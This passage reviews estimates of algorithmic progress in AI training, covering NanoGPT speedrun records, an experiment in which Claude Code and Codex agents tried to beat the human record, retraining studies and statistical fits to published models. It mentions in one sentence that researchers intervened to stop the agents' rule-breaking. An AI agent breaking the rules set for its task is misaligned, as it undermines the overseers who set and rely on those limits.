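The experiment had four rounds. In the first, the agents could read the public entries and the research literature. Claude Code got down to 3,100 steps, and Codex reached 3,296, then 3,205 after the two exchanged notes. In the second round, every idea had to pass a check for novelty, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The third and fourth rounds allowed known ideas again. Claude Code finished at 2,930 steps and Codex at 2,950, both fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

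The winning recipes combined methods that other people had posted. Claude Code's recipe used SOAP for some weight matrices and a variant called Contra-Muon for others. It also limited the size of the weights and updates and used a retuned schedule. A contestant published Contra-Muon during the experiment, and Claude Code found it only because the researchers had restarted the agent. The researchers intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check on progress, but also to stop rule-breaking and to redirect the search.

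The lead over the human record was 60 steps, or 2%, and about 20 of those steps came from removing components. The agents kept adding components and rarely checked whether the earlier ones still helped. When the researchers had Claude Code remove the components one at a time and retune some settings, several turned out to be harmful. A recipe can therefore set a record even if some of its components don't help.

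The agents also made mistakes that people make when comparing training methods. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, which led them to give up on SOAP in the first round, though both final recipes include it. Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, when loss curves can still cross. Without these errors, the agents might have found more in the novelty round, so that round's failure is only modest evidence that good new ideas are scarce.

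In August, Prime Intellect repeated the exercise with 18 models and 153 runs, and gave the agents no internet access. Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result, reducing the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, a speedup of 1.21. The researchers judged that no run had produced a fundamentally new method. Much of the progress on Track 3 can evidently be made by patiently combining and tuning known techniques, and the contest does not show how much of it would carry over to another model. It also doesn't show how much time the recipes save, because methods such as SOAP make each step slower.

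### Where the speedrun's gains came from

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, classified the 77 speedrun records up to March 2026, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes. Speedups multiply, so the total of 31 splits into factors:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 |
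| Invented during the speedrun | 1.6 |

Most of the gain came from applying what researchers already knew to an old recipe. In the first 20 records, the only invention was Muon. Inventions made up a third of the later records, but those records mostly brought small speedups. METR sorted the ideas by depth and found that shallow and moderate ones account for a speedup of about 21x. One example is faster attention software, which cut the training time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes in November 2024, a 1.43x speedup.

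These factors depend on the order in which people found the improvements. Muon's factor of 1.26 comes from the record that introduced it, although later records removed much of its overhead and every later change was tuned around it. The records also include only successes, so they don't show how much effort went into failed ideas.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) instead sorted the records by type. Gundlach asked the language model Claude to put each record into a single category, such as architecture, optimizer or systems, and checked a sample by hand. Architecture contributed the most, but this category covers activation functions, skip connections and most other algorithmic changes apart from the optimizer.

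The ranking is plausible but rough, because many records combine several changes, and labeling each record with a single change credits that change with the whole speedup. For example, the January 16, 2025 record changed the attention layers, an Adam setting and the way Muon processes its matrices. METR also used a language model for its classification, so its results are not a fully independent check.

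### Fewer operations or faster operations

Training can take less time because it uses fewer operations or because it performs them faster. To separate the two, Gundlach had Claude and Codex estimate the training tokens and FLOP for each record from its code and logs. The estimated FLOP fell almost as fast as the training time. The remaining speedup, from sources such as better software and lower-precision arithmetic, was a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and early 2026.

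Jordan's figures allow a partial check. By January 2025, the number of training tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while training time had fallen by a factor of 15. If the FLOP per token had stayed the same, other improvements would account for the remaining factor of 1.1 (15 / 13.7).

The factor of 1.1 seems hard to reconcile with the list of records. Three records from late 2024 came purely from running the same training faster: dividing Muon's work among processors (1.16), upgrading the PyTorch software (1.09) and storing intermediate results in a 16-bit format (1.05). Multiplied together, these give 1.33. The 1.1 is probably a net figure, because Muon and the more complicated architectures added overhead that better software then removed. If so, software work could have been essential to the records even though it contributes little to the final ratio.

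The result may also no longer hold. A record set after May 2026 cut the time from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds, mainly by doing more of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which does not reduce the number of operations. In Brunborg's record, the CPUs do work that the usual FLOP formula does not include.

### From a record to a yearly rate

Gundlach puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times per year in FLOP efficiency. The contest had run for only about two years, but the calculation spreads the gain over seven. Karpathy's replication follows a 2019 model, so Gundlach treats the speedrun as a replay of progress from 2019 to 2026. A total FLOP gain of about 28 then gives

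28^(1/7) ≈ 1.61 per year.

A 31-fold speedup over the contest's 22 months is a rate of 6.5 times per year. The longer period makes more sense for the early records, because they mostly applied techniques that researchers had developed since 2019. It fits the later records less well, because they came from many people working intensely on one small model, and their pace may differ from that of the field.

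The estimate also depends on the end date. With the same seven-year calculation, the 6.7-second record implies that time falls 2.4-fold per year. A single lookup trick can therefore raise the estimate from 1.6 to 2.4, which makes the speedrun an unreliable basis for a general rate.

Gundlach compares the result with that of a study Gundlach co-wrote, which retrained models using old and new methods. That study implies a gain of 2.85 times from 2019 to 2023, while a rate of 1.61 times per year implies about 6.8 times over the same period. To explain the gap, Gundlach suggests that some speedrun techniques do not work on larger models, that contestants fitted their methods too closely to the benchmark, and that the retraining study missed some innovations.

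The speedrun keeps the training text fixed, so it also doesn't measure gains from better data. Karpathy's replications matched GPT-2's scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with far less text than OpenAI had probably used, about a tenth as much for the smallest model. Including this reduction would raise the total gain from about 30-fold to 300-fold, and the yearly gain to about 2.2-fold. But OpenAI had trained on the same text many times, so part of the reduction comes from avoiding repetition. Gundlach guesses that better text alone would account for a factor of 2 to 4.

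### The original cost of GPT-2

Karpathy's code was already fast in 2024, so the speedrun can't show how much software improved before then. Gundlach estimates this from the cost of the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy replicated it for $672 in 2024. Two other causes have to come out of that ratio first. Hardware had become about 11 times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy used about a third as many operations:

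$50,000 / (11 × 3) ≈ $1,515, and $1,515 / $672 ≈ 2.25.

Better use of the hardware would then account for a factor of 2.25.

The inputs are very uncertain. OpenAI never reported how many times it went through its training text. Gundlach assumes ten, partly because twenty could push the result below 1, which would mean that software had got worse. Choosing an input because it gives a reasonable answer weakens the estimate. The hardware factor is also doubtful because it uses a peak speed for the H100 of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which in 16-bit arithmetic applies only to matrices with half their entries set to zero. The peak for ordinary matrices is half as high, which would reduce the hardware factor to about 5.5 and double the software factor to 4.5. Gundlach acknowledges that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

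Parker Whitfill's estimate, as reported by METR, differs much more. It puts the total speedup since 2019 at 707 times on fixed hardware, including gains from faster attention software and 16-bit arithmetic, and the FLOP-efficiency gain at 1.6 to 1.7 times per year. Over seven years, that annual gain compounds to between 27 and 41 times, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for everything else. Gundlach's two factors, 2.25 before 2024 and 1.1 after, multiply to only 2.5. METR compares the 707 with a figure of about 75 from Gundlach, but the 75 appears to be $50,000 divided by $672. That ratio stops in 2024 and includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so the two totals measure different things.

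### Techniques that may not scale

Jordan agrees that some of the speedrun's techniques are unlikely to work in large models, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Other changes help only with the benchmark. One record saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible next tokens during validation, which lowers the measured loss without improving training.

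Jordan scaled up the recipe of October 18, 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters as evidence that the methods carry over to larger models. The resulting model matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's replication. At 124 million parameters, the two records from that date were 3.4 and 3.75 times faster than Karpathy's run. The gain was smaller in the model with 12 times more parameters, though the comparison at that size used HellaSwag and the one at 124 million used validation loss.

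Gundlach likewise finds similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger in the small model. A second speedrun, with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92, provides little further evidence about individual techniques. Most of its improvement came at once, when contestants applied the methods they had developed on the smaller model.

Muon is the clearest case of a speedrun invention that spread beyond the contest, since developers have used it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It is also one of the few techniques from the contest that other researchers have compared with a tuned baseline at several scales. Most of the others have been measured only by the time they saved on this one small model when added to the record-holding recipe of the time.

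## Experiments that retrain old and new methods

Researchers can directly compare methods from different years by training an old method and a newer one on the same data until both reach the same target, then comparing the FLOP each needed. Hardware speed does not affect the result, but tuning does, and old methods are easy to undertune because few people still use them.

### AlexNet-level accuracy from 2012 to 2019

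The approach goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. They measured how much computation newer networks needed to get that far, mostly by training public versions of them:

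FLOP = passes through the data × images per pass × FLOP per image.

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billion FLOP per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The number of images per pass is the same for every network, so EfficientNet's gain is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. Most of the gain comes from training for fewer passes.

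A 44-fold reduction is 2^5.46, so the compute needed for training halved about five and a half times in seven years, or once every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months. Efficiency grew by a factor of 44^(1/7), or about 1.7, per year.

The total gain depends heavily on when AlexNet's training stops. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and the last 0.3 points took another 28. If its inventors had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

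The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. With the usual schedule, many of the newer networks reached the target at exactly pass 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Leaving out AlexNet may have left it only slightly undertuned, because the target is AlexNet's own final accuracy and smoothing barely changed the final accuracy of the other networks. Another bias favors AlexNet, because its inventors tuned it for this level of accuracy, while the newer networks' designers were aiming much higher.

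The measure counts only the compute used in the final training run. The factor of 44 therefore excludes the automated architecture search that produced part of EfficientNet's design. It also excludes savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better software. Hernandez and Brown think the largest omission is the gain from AlexNet itself, which can't be measured this way because no earlier system had reached its accuracy.

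The rate also varies between tasks. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 1/61 of the computation. Estimates also differ within image classification. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used a statistical model instead of retraining and estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute (training computation multiplied by the compute-efficiency gain) about every nine months. Its 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25 months includes the 16-month figure.

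### Taking a modern Transformer apart

An experiment with one easy target cannot show whether the gain would be larger in bigger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated this for language models, to explain an earlier statistical estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter using about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, tried at least three learning rates for each version, and compared the computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. This is an easy target. A model that reaches it gives the right token a typical probability of 0.5%, compared with 3.8% at the NanoGPT speedrun's target.

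| Change | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of ordinary layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Best instead of worst of three learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

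Gundlach and colleagues also trained an LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. At this scale, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in the November 2025 version of the paper, and 7.9 times in a later revision. In the 2025 version, they multiplied the 6.3 by rough estimates from other papers for mixtures of experts (a factor of 2), better datasets (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6). The total gain was only about 60 times.

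### Gains that overlap

Multiplying the gains in the table would overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, activation and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted efficiency for the modern version of 3.55 times that of the Retro one, but the researchers measured only 1.33 times. Removing one modern component can do extra damage because the rest no longer work well together.

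When gains overlap, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are removed. Suppose that removing A doubles the compute needed for training, removing B also doubles it, and removing both multiplies it by 2.5. If A is removed first, it gets credit for a factor of 2 and B for 1.25. Removing B first reverses these factors. Gundlach and colleagues avoid choosing an order by scaling down the logarithms of all the gains by the same proportion until the product of the gains equals the combined effect. With the combined effect of 1.33, this reduces the largest gain in the table from 1.87 to about 1.15.

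The overlap between the Transformer's own components may be smaller than the figure of 1.33 suggests. That figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training curves gives 2.7, which is much closer to the 3.55 predicted from the separate gains. The 2.7 is probably the fairer comparison, since the separate gains also appear to come from individual curves. The overlap is clearer for the whole change from LSTM to modern Transformer, where the predicted gain is 21.7 and the two methods give 7.9 and 5.9.

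### How two lines that are not parallel produce a growing gain

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The Transformer's line was steeper, so its advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The lines for the modern and Retro Transformers were nearly parallel, as were those for AdamW and gradient descent, so those gains hardly depended on scale.

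Two scaling laws with different exponents show why the gain grows. Let C be the training computation, and suppose the loss above its floor is

LSTM: A · C^(−a)
Transformer: B · C^(−b), with b larger than a.

If the Transformer uses C, the LSTM needs a larger amount C′ to reach the same loss:

A · C′^(−a) = B · C^(−b), so C′ / C = K · C^(b/a − 1),

where K is a constant. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain keeps growing as long as both laws hold.

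In the November 2025 version, the Transformer's exponent b is 0.094, and an LSTM exponent a of 0.066 roughly reproduces the two measured gains. With these values, the gain grows as compute to the power b/a − 1, which is about 0.42. Using 30 times as much compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 4.2, from 6.3 to just under 27, and every tenfold increase multiplies it by about 2.7.

A one-time invention can therefore look like steady yearly progress. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year. At that rate, the exponents above imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by a factor of 1.8 per year even if nobody improved the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of a series of ever-larger modern Transformers over LSTMs grows 63% per year. The same series shows no growth when measured against a simpler Transformer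 with a parallel scaling line. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the baseline method is stated.

### From 26 to several thousand

To get a total for the whole field, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to the compute budget they assign to notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The published totals differ:

| Version and end date | Total gain | LSTM to Transformer | Chinchilla rebalancing | Everything else |
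|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, up to 2023 | 6,930 | 725 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| November 2025, up to 2025 | 21,400 | 846 | nearly 10 | about 2.5 |
| Later revision, up to 2023 | 3,360 | 352 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 still gives the first version's total gain of 6,930 times, but the revised total of 3,360 is the better one to use. Over eleven years, the revised total corresponds to a gain of about 2.1 times per year, and the first version's to 2.23.

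Chinchilla rebalancing is the switch from the 2020 scaling rule, which put too much of any extra compute into larger models, to the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues. It corrected a badly chosen setting, much as retuning a baseline does. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gain from rebalancing with a formula instead of training models to measure it. An error in this calculation would not change the total gain much, because their experiments compare LSTMs with Transformers that already get enough data, and the formula affects only how much of the gap between the two they attribute to rebalancing.

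Most of the total efficiency gain disappears if training compute stays fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that, in the November 2025 version, the gain from 2017 to 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. People who train small models have therefore gained far less from the same inventions.

The total gain also depends partly on the choice of compute budget, which sets how far the two lines are extended. The 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP budget comes from a trend line through many notable models, and the largest runs used far more. At the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3 405B, the two-line formula above gives a gain of about 190,000 from the same inventions.

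### How reliable the extrapolation is

The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the budgets they are meant to describe. Epoch AI notes that the runs went up to about 10^18 FLOP for Transformers but stayed under 10^17 for LSTMs. In the 2025 version, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the lines only to points above 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's slope comes from about one order of magnitude of compute. An LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22, so its line has to stay straight for about eight orders of magnitude beyond the data.

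A small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. The next table keeps the Transformer's exponent at 0.094 and its gain at 10^15 FLOP at 6.3, and changes only the LSTM's exponent:

| LSTM exponent | Gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 36 | 30,000 |
| 0.066 | 27 | 6,600 |
| 0.070 | 20 | 1,700 |

The three cases differ by less than a factor of two at the scale of the experiments, but by a factor of 17 at the scale the conclusion is about. The paper's revision lowered the LSTM-to-Transformer factor from 725 to 352, which is about the size of change one should expect.

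The LSTM's slope also depends on how well the researchers tuned it. They gave it the same learning-rate search as the Transformers, which removes the most obvious source of bias, but other settings matter too. They first tried published settings that included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. With a loss floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.066, getting the same reduction by scaling up would take about eight times as much compute, which is more than the 6.3-fold gap between the LSTM and the Transformer at small scale.

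Other choices in the experiment could have flattened the LSTM's line. The LSTMs had one layer at every size, while the Transformers became deeper as they grew. The LSTMs also learned from only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformers could use 128, and longer context tends to matter more as a model improves. Gundlach and colleagues based these choices partly on earlier work in which one layer did best at a similar size, and they acknowledge that better settings might change the slope. They found little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas many groups have spent years studying how to scale Transformers.

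Independent estimates give some support to a large gain, but they are lower than the extrapolated one. The 2025 version extrapolates a factor of 91 for the switch from LSTM to Transformer at the scale of 2017 models. Gundlach and colleagues cite another group's estimate of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP, and the statistical study behind the 22,000-fold figure estimated a factor of 60. If the extrapolation is already somewhat high at that scale, it could be much too high at 1,000 times that scale. The Transformer's advantage seems likely to grow with scale, but the estimate of the total gain could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

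The treatment of mixtures of experts may push the total in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a factor of 2 at every scale, based on other papers. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain over ordinary Transformers grew with compute, one estimating 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 times at 10^20. A reader of *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, the team's own summary of the paper, suggests in a comment that older comparisons may have found smaller gains because they gave both models the same number of tokens per active parameter, while a mixture of experts needs more to perform at its best. The reader uses another paper's data to estimate gains of 3 times when one in 8 experts is active and 6 times when one in 32 is.

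### The optimizer's share

Since the factors multiply, each one's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. For the revised total of 3,360, the shares are:

| Source | Factor | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixtures of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |

Optimizers seem to contribute nothing to this total, because Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTMs and both kinds of Transformer with Adam or AdamW, which performed almost identically in their tests. Mixtures of experts account for a factor of 2, and the changes since the Retro Transformer account for 1.33. Their product is close to the factor of 2.6, so there is no gain left to attribute to an optimizer. Learning-rate schedules are part of the 1.33, but their separate gain is below 1.05, which is less than 1% of the total.

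AdamW's gain of 1.67 gives a rough idea of what the optimizer would add. As an independent factor, it would raise the total to about 5,600 and account for 6% of it. This share is small mainly because the comparison with LSTMs makes the total so large. Without the two scale-dependent changes, only the factor of 2.6 would remain, and AdamW would account for about a third of the combined gain.

The figure of 1.67 probably understates AdamW's value in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues used batches of about 8,000 tokens (64 sequences of 128 tokens), while Wen and colleagues used roughly half a million tokens per batch. Such small batches favour plain gradient descent. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with gradient descent when batches exceeded 128 sequences. They also used an unusually high momentum of 0.98, which another group had found to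 narrow the gap between gradient descent and Adam.

Muon falls outside the period that ends in 2023. With a constant gain of 1.4, the upper end of what careful comparisons have found, it would account for about 4% of a total this large. The 44-fold gain in image classification is even weaker evidence about optimizers, because Hernandez and Brown trained almost every network using gradient descent with momentum and the same settings.

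### Better training data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text, so they did not test datasets. They took their factor of 3 for better data from a study in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. The creators of one newer dataset claim a factor of 10.

*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, tested the effect of data directly by combining seven model recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), with seven public text collections from the same years. Each training run used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so the experiment scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, most of them multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data was 12.0 times as compute-efficient as the oldest, and the newest recipe was 3.7 times as compute-efficient as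 the oldest. The recipe gain includes six years of changes to the architecture, optimizer and schedule, and equals only 1.24 times per year.

The gains from data and from the training recipe overlap, like those from the Transformer's components. Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but changing the data and the recipe together gave a gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years. The essay calls the two gains mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. That analysis used one run per combination at a single budget, and the joint measurement tests independence more directly.

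The ratio between the gains from data and from recipes could be quite different in large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The questions also favour some kinds of text. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, an older and much smaller collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The experiment thoroughly tuned only the learning rate, which may have held back some of the recipes.

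Data also seems important to the fall in training cost. Karpathy's nanochat, which is newer than the replications behind the speedrun, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 1/600 of the original's estimated cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this reduction might combine factors of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from better software. These factors are guesses chosen to be consistent with the known total, so they add little independent evidence.

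A 12-fold gain from data may not fully explain the 6.5-fold gap between Gundlach and colleagues' revised total of 3,360 and the statistical estimate of 22,000, because the 12-fold figure is based on scores on test questions and the 22,000 on how well models predict text. A dataset can improve test scores much more than text prediction.

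## Statistical estimates from published models

Retraining is expensive, and nobody has compared old and new methods this way at the scale of the largest models. Researchers can instead study published models. For each one, they need the training compute, the release date and some measure of performance. If newer models beat older ones that used the same compute, something other than compute must have improved.

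Researchers can turn data on published models into a yearly rate of efficiency gain in two ways. One is to fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date. This uses every model in the data, but the estimate depends on the form of the equation. The other is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date. This requires fewer assumptions, but only the few models that set a new record affect the result.

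### A scaling law that includes the date

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted such an equation to image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Epoch AI's summary of that work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, attributes roughly 45% of the improvement in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

Two years later, they joined Anson Ho and others in applying the idea to text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. It starts from the two-term scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumes that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. If T is the number of years since a reference year, then

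N_eff = N · e^(g_N · T)
D_eff = D · e^(g_D · T).

A model with N parameters and D training tokens in year T does as well as one with N_eff parameters and D_eff tokens would have done in the reference year. Putting these into the scaling law, without a floor, gives

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−α · g_N · T) + (B / D^β) · e^(−β · g_D · T).

The fit yields the two exponents and the yearly rate at which each term shrinks. Dividing each term's rate by its exponent gives the growth rate of effective parameters or effective data.

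| | Exponent | Yearly decline of the term | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Data | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.90 |

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates add up to 0.96. Each year's methods therefore do the work of e^0.96, or about 2.6, times as much compute as the previous year's. The compute needed for a fixed loss halves in

ln 2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

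The published estimate is that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the median from repeated fits to resampled data, and it is equivalent to a gain of 2.7 times per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times per year from a 2024 study, apparently this one.

Neither growth rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Fits with a higher rate for parameters had a lower rate for data, so the sum of the two rates is estimated much more precisely than either one. The researchers also tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the main interval with updated data and got 1.5 to 64 times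 per year, around the same central estimate, but the original, narrower interval is still quoted most often.

The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain comes from extending this trend from 2014 to 2023. No two models in the data show a gain of even 10,000-fold. The paper that estimated the trend warns that gains may depend on scale. It attributes 5% to 40% of the improvement in performance to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets, because training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

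### Tracking the least compute for a fixed capability

Following the minimum seems simpler, but the answer can depend heavily on the chosen target. Erdil and Besiroglu showed this with image classifiers:

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

A halving time of 7.7 months is an efficiency gain of about 3 times per year, while one of 0.67 months would be a gain of about 250,000 times per year. The highest target was close to the best accuracy anyone had reached, so few models could have met it, and those few had appeared over a short period.

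*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applies the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of compute and measures performance by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher found the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

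The median slope implies a gain of 16 times per year, and a weighted average of the slopes implies 57 times. Scher chose the weights by judgement, favouring scores with more data. The difference comes largely from the target score of 45, where a line fitted to six models that appeared within seven months implies a gain of 30,000 times per year. Without that target, the weighted average is about 25.

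A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some score, the next model to reach it looks like a bigger advance than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same target with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection but still preferred the median.

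Scher also directly compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-72B, which was released about 7.5 months earlier. The newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40 times per year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it generates many more tokens and costs more to use. When Scher compared versions of the two models without the further training for reasoning, their scores were very close.

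This method measures catch-up, or how fast others can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is reachable and can learn from the leading model's published methods or even its outputs. Scher's overall estimate is a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

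Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model m has a single capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope s_b, so that

score = σ(s_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that overlap with both.

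To get a rate of progress, they related capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + q.

Here k is the improvement from more compute, and q is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, which keeps improvements in the recipe from inflating it. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models q rose by 0.297 per year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by

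e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times per year.

The estimate of k comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's LLaMA. The first generation gives a rate of 5× per year, the second 4× and the third 20×, with intervals that together span 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third estimate but found no good reason to exclude it.

They also tracked the least compute needed to reach each of ten capability levels, much as Scher did. The estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times per year, with a median of 10. They put these results in an appendix because each trend line is based on so few models. Scher objects that this is no worse than estimating k from twelve models. Both objections seem fair, but under either method the rate is probably higher than 3 times per year once the data include recent models.

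### Inference prices

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but they do publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running language models between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so a model that reasons at length counts as more expensive. They then fitted

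ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for the same score.

Among models that offered the best score for their price, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Competition could explain part of this decline, so the researchers repeated the analysis for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can host and which should sell near cost. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was a factor of about 3 per year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the factor was 3.2, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

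Before any of these adjustments, the rate was 31 times per year for the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 times per year for the lowest, so this method's estimate also depends on the target.

The larger problem is that price measures the cost of using a model rather than training it. Developers can lower the cost of use by training smaller models for longer, so inference prices could fall quickly even if training had become no more efficient.

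### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed some developers to be more efficient than others. Their data cover 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted

logit(score) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

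The period effect for the latest models is 0.692 relative to the earliest. Dividing by 0.789 converts it into compute:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5.

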